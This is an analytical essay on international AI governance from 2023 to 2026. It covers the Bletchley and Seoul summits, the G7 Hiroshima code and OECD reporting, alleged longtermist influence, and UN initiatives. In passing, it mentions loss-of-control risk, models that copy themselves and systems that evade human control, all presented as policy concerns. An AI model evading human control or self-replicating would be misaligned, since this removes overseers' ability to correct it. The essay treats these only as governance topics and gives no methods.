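The verbs follow the same pattern. The signatories "welcome", "affirm" and "recognise" when they write about rights and development. They use "resolve", the closest they come to a promise, four times. Two uses concern frontier AI alone, one concerns cooperation on "the broad range of risks", and one combines the global dialogue with more research on frontier safety. They never resolve to do anything specific about bias or the digital divide.

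The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "inclusive" six times but never uses "discrimination" or "inequality". It does not mention the people who label data for AI companies, although many of them work in Kenya, which signed it. But it does not use "existential" or "extinction" either, or mention future generations. It discusses present risks before frontier risks and calls the present ones "critically important". Read on its own, the declaration is a fairly balanced description of AI's dangers, followed by a plan to work on some of them.

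That plan was not binding, provided no funding and set no deadline apart from an agreement to meet again in 2024. The agenda claim is therefore right about the Declaration's priorities, but the signatories committed to rather little on catastrophic risk as well.

Participants talked about inequality more than the Declaration suggests. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) records a widespread view that governments should tackle current harms with the same energy as frontier risks. Participants discussed biased training data, the obstacles that women and minorities face, and developing countries that would feel AI's effects but lack the means to build it. Equity was also on a list of eight ideas for future summits, but it came last, after an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure and a debate about open-source models.

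Britain also used the summit to announce an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa, with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners. This money for narrowing the gap between countries was similar in scale to the £100 million that Britain had put into its task force, and it is the best evidence that developing countries got more than words from Bletchley. However, it came from a handful of donors, and the other governments contributed nothing.

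### The critics and the organisers' reply

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit a "missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event", overly focused on speculation about the remote "existential risks" of systems that the same corporations were building. They wrote about people losing their jobs because of an algorithm or having their postcode count against them in a loan application, and about biometric surveillance and discredited forms of predictive policing.

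The letter drew much of its weight from its union signatories, including the International Trade Union Confederation, which has 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. No union was on the guest list, which bears out the complaint that the organisers had marginalised workers. The description "closed door" was also fair, since the main discussions took place in private. However, civil society was only partly excluded, as the guest list included two signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

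It was harsh to call the subject "speculation" when many leading researchers had signed a public warning about it. Yet the roundtable on loss of control concluded that the models of 2023 did not present an existential risk, and that it was unclear whether developers could ever build systems that would substantially evade human control. It also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from later models. The organisers and the letter's signatories disagreed less about the models of 2023 than about how far a government should prepare for later ones.

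Most of the letter's examples would be familiar to a British worker or borrower, and it said little about the AI divide. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, looked beyond Europe. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh described workers in Kenya who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic material for ChatGPT, and residents of Quilicura in Chile, where a Google data centre could worsen the effects of drought. Kenya and Chile both signed the Declaration, but it mentions neither problem.

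Marsh also replied to the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, who had said the summit was needed because nobody had done in-depth work solely on frontier AI. He thought frontier risk already had the backing of rich organisations with close ties to technology companies, as well as the attention of journalists, and that governments should act as a counterweight without ignoring the risk. He thought the agreement on testing could be useful if the new institutes also examined labour, data collection and environmental effects.

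The most prominent criticism came from a participant, then US vice-president Kamala Harris, in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. In Harris (2023), *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons were profound threats that demanded global action. She then suggested that other harms were also existential for those who suffer them: a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She wanted "AI safety" to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

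Harris was stretching the word "existential", and measures to prevent a wrongful imprisonment have little in common with measures to prevent extinction. The speech was still important because it showed that the most powerful government at the summit did not accept the host's division between frontier safety and everything else. Harris also announced that ten foundations had committed $200 million to purposes that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. None of her examples came from a poor country, so her full spectrum covered mainly harms within societies.

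In *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), an introduction written before the event, the organisers said the summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control because these were novel and urgent. They said this was "not to minimise" misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation. They thought countries could handle those problems better through their own laws and existing international processes, and named the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7 Hiroshima Process. A short meeting needed a narrow topic, and they did not want to duplicate that work.

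This answers the agenda claim well if the other bodies do their part. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), the Council of Europe later produced the first international treaty on AI, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Britain helped to negotiate it. Britain's record was weaker at home, where Sunak said before the summit that the country would not rush to regulate AI, so workers who wanted protection from biased software could not expect much from domestic regulation.

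The organisers' answer, that other forums could address these concerns, is less convincing as a reply to the claim of exclusion. The OECD consists mainly of rich countries, the G7 entirely so, and the Council of Europe is a regional body. A government such as Malawi's that was absent from Bletchley would also have had no seat in most of these forums.

The summit did well by the host's own aims, which Gill (2023) described as narrow. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, he wrote that the announcements were at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. They included the testing agreement, the scientific report, further summits and a permanent AI Safety Institute in Britain.

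The institute's remit was at first broader than the summit's, covering "all the risks" from bias and misinformation to loss of control, according to the Chair's Summary. In February 2025 a new British government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as Fortune (2025) reported. The institute had earlier invited grant applications on such subjects. When Fortune asked who would monitor bias instead, the government had not replied by publication, which leaves it unclear how the promise to address present harms elsewhere would be kept.

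### Longtermist influence on British policy

Critics attributed the summit's subject partly to the influence of effective altruism, the movement from which much of longtermism grew. The evidence for this influence concerns money, staff and language.

Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the non-profit The Citizens, traced financial links between the task force and the effective altruism movement. David Krueger, one of two expert researchers on the task force, had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to the movement. Paul Christiano, another member, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement, and his Alignment Research Center became one of the government's partners for the summit. Open Philanthropy was also on the guest list. Three of the four organisations that became task force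 partners that September had received money from donors in the movement.

There were also links through staff. Before the summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that studies extreme risks, was arranging to lend its head of AI policy to the science ministry one day a week. In June, Clifford had encouraged an audience of effective altruists in London to consider joining the government. A spokesperson said Clifford was not part of the core movement and disputed that the movement had influenced AI policy.

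The best clue is the term "frontier" models. In July 2023 the think tank worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, academics, and staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on a paper about regulating these models, then presented it in Downing Street to the prime minister's advisers. Within weeks the government was using the term to define its summit. This is close to the kind of traceable link needed to support the claim about motive.

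However, company employees helped write the paper, and in the same month four American developers set up an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Downing Street could have picked up the word "frontier" from either longtermists or the companies. Sunak also did not adopt the paper's most demanding idea, a licence for the most powerful models, so if longtermists were steering him, they did not get the policy that would have constrained the companies most.

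The funding is also hard to interpret because in 2021 Greaves and MacAskill could find only one major foundation that made AI risk a key focus. A government that wanted AI risk specialists in 2023 would have hired that foundation's grantees whatever its reasons. We can infer from the grants that the movement had built up the field Britain drew on, which is a real form of influence, but not why Britain wanted the field's advice.

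A tie to effective altruism also does not make someone a longtermist. The Centre for Effective Altruism told New Humanist that the two are best viewed as separate philosophies, although the same article describes them as closely linked and reports that Open Philanthropy had funded academic work on longtermist agendas. An affiliation can also be a poor guide to a person's views. Hannah O'Rourke, a Labour organiser, sits on the advisory board of Labour for the Long Term. Novara Media's *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* treats the group as part of the effective altruism movement, but the group denies any alignment with the movement or with longtermism. In Progress' *Sunak’s AI Safety Summit*, O'Rourke criticised the summit for leaving out the people with most to lose and for ignoring who owns AI.

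Sunak had other possible motives. He wanted to make Britain the home of AI safety regulation and to keep the industry's favour. The company heads had warned him in person, and his task force was concerned with biological weapons and cyberattacks, which any security official would take seriously. His public argument, which does not depend on concern for future generations, was that existential risk was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" but would have very serious consequences if it materialised.

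The reporting therefore established that people funded by effective altruist donors advised the government, worked with it and helped supply the terms it used, but not that any of them chose the summit's subject or that Sunak would have chosen another without them. The companies' influence is at least as well documented. Amba Kak, head of the AI Now Institute, complained to Perrigo of "complete industry capture" of the conversation, though she also welcomed what she saw as a late widening of the agenda to nearer-term risks.

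### Seoul and the network of safety institutes

South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The title of the main text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, added innovation and inclusion to safety (UK government, 2024). The leaders spoke of bridging the digital divide, sharing AI's benefits fairly and using it for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, according to The Asia Business Daily. They also affirmed the need to "actively include" a wide range of voices in governance discussions, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported.

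The group of leaders who agreed to this was smaller and richer than the group at Bletchley. They represented the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union and three other high-income countries (Australia, Singapore and South Korea). No African or Latin American government signed the leaders' text, and neither did China, India or Indonesia.

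Ministers met the next day in a larger group. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed their statement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The signatories included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia, but not China. Seoul thus had two tiers, and developing countries took part only in the lower one. This supports the exclusion claim more strongly than the Bletchley guest list does, because the developing countries at Bletchley signed the same declaration as the G7.

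The division mattered because the leaders' tier agreed on the new institutions. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), the eleven signatories pledged to coordinate their work on the science of AI safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* records their agreement to establish an international network of public institutes in this field.

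At Seoul, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. They also promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These commitments went further than anything the companies had accepted at Bletchley, but they were voluntary, let each company set its own thresholds, and did not directly benefit data workers in places such as Nairobi.

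The network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya had signed the leaders' text in Seoul. Kenya was also the only African member and the only low- or middle-income country.

Kenya's membership shows that the leaders' group was not entirely closed, but how much Kenya could gain from the network depended partly on the British and American institutes, which had early access to the leading companies' models. In a review published the week before the meeting, Britain's AI Safety Institute described several joint testing exercises with its American counterpart, under an agreement the two had signed in April. Kenya would benefit more if the two institutes shared their methods and findings, and if someone tested the models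 in Swahili.

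## The G7 Hiroshima Process, 2023 to 2026

Britain kept bias and discrimination off most of the Bletchley summit's agenda. The organisers said this was partly because other forums, including the G7 Hiroshima Process, could deal with these issues. G7 leaders had launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, when generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) was spreading quickly.

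The governments' concerns were fairly immediate. Japan surveyed the G7 countries about generative AI during the negotiations, and their top worry was "false information and manipulation of public opinion", according to Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting*. American and European elections were due the following year.

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 leaders welcomed voluntary guiding principles and a more detailed voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In December they added principles, also voluntary, for everyone else who builds, sells or uses AI.

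Outsiders had little time to influence the G7's guiding principles. The European Union and the United States invited comments, but *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (Global Partners Digital, 2023) points out that the G7 published the final version three working days after the last deadline, which was barely enough time to read them. Leading AI companies had an earlier way to influence the code of conduct. It built on commitments they had signed at the White House in July 2023, according to *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* by Inflection AI, an American developer that supported the code.

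### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has a preamble and 11 actions, which makes it a good test of the agenda claim. The table groups the actions by subject and gives their numbers in the code.

| Subject | Actions | Share of the 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Dealing with vulnerabilities and misuse after release (2); sharing information about incidents (4); protecting models from theft and intrusion (6) | 3 (27%) |
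| Rights, bias and fabricated content | Marking AI-generated content (7); reducing bias in training data and protecting personal data and intellectual property (11) | 2 (18%) |
| Both of the above | Testing for risks (1); public reports on each major model (3); risk management and privacy policies (5); research on risks (8) | 4 (36%) |
| Global challenges and development | Building AI for problems such as climate change, health and education (9) | 1 (9%) |
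| Technical standards | Helping to develop and adopt them (10) | 1 (9%) |

Safety therefore features in seven actions and rights or bias in six. The balance depends slightly on how one classifies action 1, under which developers should test for seven kinds of risk. Five are safety risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; danger to health and infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. The other two are bias and discrimination, and threats to democracy and human rights. Counting action 1 under safety alone would raise the share of actions that cover safety but not rights or bias to four in 11, and leave rights or bias in five.

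The code's wording somewhat favours security. Developers "should" store their model weights securely and run a programme to detect insider threats, but are only "encouraged" to manage their training data to limit harmful bias. The code still covers discrimination much more than the Bletchley Declaration, which never uses the word. In the preamble, the G7 also tells developers to respect fairness and non-discrimination and not to deploy systems that are particularly harmful to individuals or communities.

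The agenda claim is therefore weak for the code if inequality means discrimination within societies, but much stronger if it means the gap between countries. Only action 9 deals with development. It is a request that companies "prioritize" AI for the world's greatest challenges and support digital literacy, with no target or funding. A company could meet it by publicising a health project it already had. The code does not mention developing countries, their access to computing power or the people who label data.

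### Reporting to the OECD

The G7 had promised to find ways of monitoring the code, and in March 2024 its ministers gave the job to the OECD. The OECD ran a pilot that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries and opened a reporting framework in February 2025.

An organisation can report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China met none of these conditions when the framework opened, so its developers could not take part. According to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for the Hiroshima AI Process), the first version had 39 questions in seven sections. The sections covered how organisations identify risks, manage and secure against them, inform users about their systems, govern themselves, mark AI content, fund research on safety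 and societal risks, and advance "human and global interests".

The OECD then checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it does not check whether the answers are true. It publishes the report in full, and the organisation is supposed to file a new one every year.

A company that never reports faces no penalty. Neither Meta nor Elon Musk's xAI appears in the OECD list of reports, which runs to late November 2026. For companies that do report, the only penalty is removal from a web page of participants. The OECD may remove an organisation that has not reported for over a year, ignores a request for more information, or is found to have given false information or acted contrary to its own report. But the OECD does not check the substance of reports, so someone else would have to discover any false information.

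Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports and found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. This was partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" According to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft wrote 60 pages, Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea wrote 14, and Anthropic wrote ten. Length is a poor guide to quality, however, because about a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents.

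On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The OECD (2026) simplified the form and separated the questions for companies that develop models from those for companies that build applications or use AI. It also updated the framework to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The main aim was to attract small and medium-sized firms. The table shows the number of reports under each version by country.

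| Country | First version, 2025 | Version 2.0, to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Italy and the United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| All other countries | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Version 2.0 attracted a wider range of organisations, including the operator of the Paris metro, but they did not come from a wider range of countries. The G7's share of the reports rose from 80% to 86%. Most of the increase came from France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. Infosys of India is still the only company from a developing country, and there are no reports from Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

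More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0, but fewer than half of them had done so by late November. Amazon, the French developer Mistral AI and the Japanese telecoms operator SoftBank were among those that had not. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so they have not broken the pledge, but SoftBank's last report, from April 2025, is well past the one-year limit.

Bogen and colleagues found that voluntary reporting could still help companies notice gaps in their own procedures and give business customers something to compare. A hospital in Nairobi choosing between two American models could read both suppliers' reports, but without error rates it would learn little about which model was safer for its patients.

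### The Friends Group

Japan set up the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that support "the spirit" of the process. By October 2025 its members were 57 countries and the European Union, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). Of these countries, 31 were in Europe, 11 in South, East and South-East Asia, five in Latin America, three in the Middle East (including Türkiye), two in North America and two in Oceania. The three African members were Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria. The group had no low-income countries and did not include China.

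By August 2026 the group had grown to 69 countries and the European Union (春夏冬 [Akinai], *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*, 2026). Kazakhstan, Peru and Switzerland were among the newer members. The group is far larger than the 28 governments at Bletchley, and it includes developing countries such as Cambodia and Laos that did not attend that summit.

Members of the Hiroshima Process Friends Group had no part in writing the texts they support. The G7 issued its code of conduct about six months before the group existed, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications records that Kenya and Nigeria joined in May 2024, Cambodia that September and Viet Nam in December. The G7 describes the code as a "living document" that it will review in consultation with others, so members could in principle suggest changes. But the group has no published procedure for amending the code, and its programme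 for 2026 includes no proposed amendments. In practice, members endorse the code and cooperate on using it.

That cooperation is mostly about capacity-building and the use of AI. Members adopted the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, at a meeting of 34 countries from the group. The plan includes World Bank courses in Japan on skills, infrastructure and AI in local languages; online training for developing countries from Japan's aid agency; and a UN Development Programme project to help 14 governments with computing power and technical training for Africa. Thailand, Singapore and Egypt lead or co-lead some of the workshops. Only one of the 20 projects in the plan's annex, a workshop by the European non-profit SaferAI, is mainly about large-scale risks from frontier AI.

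The plan is thus much closer than the code to what developing countries have asked for, but it is less clear how much it adds. All the projects are voluntary, and several entries describe work that companies were already doing. Autodesk, an American software firm, lists the "transparency cards" it has already published, and Salesforce lists its free learning platform.

The World Economic Forum (2025) argued that the Hiroshima Process gives countries still developing their AI institutions a flexible way to align with shared principles before they regulate. A small ministry can adopt an existing code faster than it can write one. But this code is addressed to the developers of the most advanced systems, nearly all of them abroad, and endorsing it gives the ministry no power over them.

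### Évian and the return to frontier risk

The G7 leaders had become less attached to the Hiroshima Process by June 2026, when they met at Évian in France. Three weeks earlier, their digital ministers had welcomed version 2.0 of its reporting framework, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. But the leaders' texts did not mention the process, as Tanner and colleagues noted.

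In an unprecedented step, France invited AI executives to a working lunch with the leaders, where they discussed regulation, networks and infrastructure. The guests came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral AI, along with several start-ups. Japan Herald's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders* also names Cohere of Canada, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy, Sakana AI of Japan and Synthesia of Britain. All of these companies are from G7 countries.

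France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the summit. This was an improvement on the drafting of the code, but the five countries' influence on the outcome is hard to see. Apart from children's online safety, the leaders' AI discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

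They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models from companies such as Anthropic. This may matter more to countries outside the G7 than anything in the code. Anthropic's Mythos model can find flaws in software, so a government with access could repair its hospital and tax systems before attackers found the same flaws, while a government left out of the scheme would have to wait.

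The G7 addressed frontier risk more directly in October 2026, when its digital ministers met online. The French chair's statement named cybersecurity problems, unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and the misuse of AI to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Akinai reports that the ministers considered setting up a high-level group to coordinate their response, and that the statement lists the Hiroshima reporting framework among the existing tools they could use.

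The five partner countries from Évian were also invited to that meeting, but only for the session on protecting young people. The G7 governments and the OECD discussed frontier AI without them, although the French presidency recognised in the same statement that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are global by nature. This is clearer evidence of exclusion than a short list of invited countries, because the five were already taking part in the meeting but were left out of the discussion of AI security.

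Japan has continued to promote the process. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi highlighted it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Two days later Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Assembly that AI must have rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The Hiroshima code does not meet that standard, no matter how many states endorse it. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reported that in November Takaichi told another French-hosted meeting that cyberattacks and loss of control required international cooperation.

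### Longtermism or rich-country rule-making

The Hiroshima Process shows little sign of longtermism. The code does not mention extinction, existential risk or future generations. The G7 governments began with a worry about disinformation, and Japan's foreign ministry, in *AI Diplomacy*, links its governance work to "promoting the global expansion of Japan's AI business". The code does include models that copy themselves, a typical concern of researchers who study catastrophic risk, but this is one of seven risks under one of 11 actions, and governments can worry about such models for the sake of people alive today. The later interest in loss of control came after models had become far more capable, so it does not need a longtermist explanation either.

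The better-supported criticism is that a few rich countries wrote the rules and left companies free to ignore them. The UN counted 118 countries outside the major discussions, using a sample that included G7 and OECD initiatives of this kind. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit that belongs to the group of organisations supporting the process, welcomed the code but told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give people enough legal protection. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records that it asked for enforceable laws, a ban on AI that violates human rights, and a duty to shut down any system that evades human control. CAIDP wanted both to protect people's rights now and to prepare for a loss of control.

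## The United Nations response, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, the month the G7 published its code of conduct, UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, to recommend how countries should govern AI together. The group consulted more than 500 specialists and received over 250 written submissions. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), makes seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The report is best known for counting the countries that earlier efforts had left out.

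### Where the figure of 118 countries comes from

The Advisory Body chose seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of them each of the 193 UN member states had joined. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

The seven initiatives were the OECD's AI principles (2019), the G20's AI principles (2019), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a G7 ministers' statement (2023), the Bletchley Declaration (2023), the Seoul ministers' statement (2024) and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024). A country counted as a party if its own government had endorsed the text. Membership of the European Union or the African Union alone did not count.

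| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |
| All UN members | 118 of 193 | 61% |

The seven countries in every initiative were the G7 members. The sample included a G7 statement that only they could endorse, so no other country could have joined more than six of the seven initiatives. Two countries joined six. Without the G7 statement, nine countries would have been in every initiative, and the number in none would still have been 118.

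The figure of 118 depends on a different choice. The Advisory Body left out two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024 and the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. Every UN member has a seat in the Assembly, so including either resolution would have cut the number of countries that took part in none of the sampled initiatives from 118 to about zero. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of who takes part outside the UN. But a reader who doesn't know that the figure excludes UN initiatives could conclude that 118 governments have no say anywhere.

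The count also gives every country and every signature equal weight. China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration, so they are not among the 118. The excluded countries therefore have a much smaller share of the world's people than of its governments. But the count also treats Rwanda's signature at Bletchley as equal to Britain's, although Britain chose the subject and the guests. The figure is good evidence of how many countries were left out, but almost no evidence of how much influence the participants had.

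UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) repeated the figure in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), where the Scientific Panel found it. The three UN publications therefore rely on a single count. UNCTAD's summary table of the initiatives lists the Hiroshima Process Friends Group instead of the G7's own statement. Counting that group's members would probably have lowered the total, since it includes countries such as Cambodia that never signed the Bletchley Declaration.

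Many of the absent countries supply content moderators and rare-earth metals to the AI industry. UNCTAD argues that rules written without these countries may overlook poor working conditions and damage from mining. Kenya's signature at Bletchley shows that taking part does not by itself prevent such omissions.

The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, counted policies instead of seats. Its *Governance Gaps* (2025) covers 734 AI policy instruments issued between 2011 and 2024 by governments, companies and non-profits in 78 countries and regional organisations. The United States issued 131 of them, and all of sub-Saharan Africa issued 15. The Global South's share rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024, but that includes China, which has issued more than any other developing country. The institute warns that its records for 2024 may be incomplete and that some governments publish less than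 others, so the actual gap may be somewhat smaller. Rich countries have produced most of the instruments, though only 4% of the total are binding laws or agreements.

### The American and Chinese resolutions

The two General Assembly resolutions that the Advisory Body left out of its sample came from the two leading AI powers. The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the American representative said her country had worked with more than 120 others on the text. She spoke of AI's existential challenges, but the example she gave was false content in an election year.

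In the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), member states first resolve to bridge the AI divide, then list seven ways to help developing countries, including technical assistance, financing and access to computing power. They call on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. In the longest paragraph, they encourage 17 kinds of safeguard, from action against biased training data to help for workers who may lose their jobs. Despite its origin, the resolution is not a frontier safety text, though some of these safeguards overlap with the summits' agenda. For example, the member states want governments to encourage developers to test systems before release and let outsiders report flaws, misuse and incidents.

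Ten African countries were among the 55 that first sponsored the draft, whereas only three were at Bletchley. Sponsors do not necessarily write much of a text, but the draft's emphasis on development suggests that the United States needed to offer them something.

China's resolution, 78/311, followed on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 sponsors and American support. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American text "more general" and said China's concentrated on capacity-building. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), as the Chinese resolution is titled, encourages richer countries to share knowledge, train workers and set up joint laboratories. It also calls for "proactive measures" against racism and algorithmic bias.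 It mentions minimising AI's risks but proposes no testing.

The Chinese resolution also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Fu used the occasion to attack a proposed American rule that would restrict investment in Chinese AI, so the phrase was probably meant to oppose American restrictions as well as to address the needs of poorer countries.

Both powers promised, in almost the same words, to narrow the AI divide, but neither resolution committed any money. Both resolutions encouraged more funding without saying who should pay or how much. The only task with a deadline in the Chinese resolution was a report by the Secretary-General on the challenges facing developing countries, which he had to produce "within existing resources".

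### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. AI is the last of the Compact's five objectives. The table compares the AI part of the first draft, from April 2024, with the adopted text.

| Subject | First draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| AI divide | Training, guidance for officials, cooperation among developing countries on computing power and data | Much the same, with added references to affordable computing, open models and high-performance computing |
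| Safety | Countries would promote non-military safety standards developed through the AI safety summits | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, human oversight, and a call for technical standards that uphold safety |
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months, with early warnings if necessary | Assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities, with no timetable |
| Dialogue | Yearly, with experts from government AI safety institutes among the participants | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders", with no mention of safety institutes |
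| Financing | A global fund, with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions for 2025 | The Secretary-General would propose voluntary financing options |

The first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* would have connected the UN to the summits. The next draft, from May, replaced the proposed dialogue with a yearly contact group of officials responsible for AI safety and governance. By September, negotiators had removed the most specific work on safety, which involved the summits, the safety institutes and the early warnings. They had also removed the most specific promise to poorer countries, the $100 million.

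The fund was in difficulty from the start. At an early meeting, governments asked what it would add and what it would cost them, according to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*. Surasky (2024) compared the later drafts and found that in August negotiators inserted the word "voluntary" into the financing paragraph and deleted a phrase directing the investment "especially" to developing countries. He did not think money was a major obstacle to agreement by then, but South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025) describes financing as a key point throughout the talks. Both accounts can be right, since governments had less to disagree about once they had made contributions voluntary and dropped the target. The wider proposal for an AI capacity fund continued after the Compact.

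The final version of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* offers more to governments than to individuals. Its section on AI covers support for developing countries, local languages and AI's effects on jobs and the environment, but does not use the words "bias" or "discrimination", which appear instead in a passage on data standards. The compact makes several promises relevant to a ministry in Lusaka that wants computing power, but a woman there whom a lender's software has unfairly rejected will find general references to human rights and accountability.

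Nothing in the Compact is legally binding. Governments "commit" to its goals while "taking into account different national realities", and companies can choose whether to endorse it. Within a year, the Assembly carried out the commitments on the panel and the dialogue, the two in the AI part that it could fulfil without waiting for national governments or companies.

### The objections

China, Russia and the United States rejected an earlier draft of the Compact, according to Devex's *Who will control the internet*. In late August 2024 the diplomats leading the talks tried a "silence procedure", under which a text passes if nobody objects by a deadline. Surasky names Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India as objectors. They wanted the Compact to require technology companies to respect the laws of the countries where they operate, and to rule out sanctions that affect digital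 cooperation.

Several of the disputed passages concerned AI, including those setting up the panel and the dialogue and one promising "meaningful participation of all stakeholders". Surasky concluded that the main concerns were familiar political ones, namely human rights, openness and the role of non-governmental groups. He reports no dispute over whether AI's dangers were near or remote.

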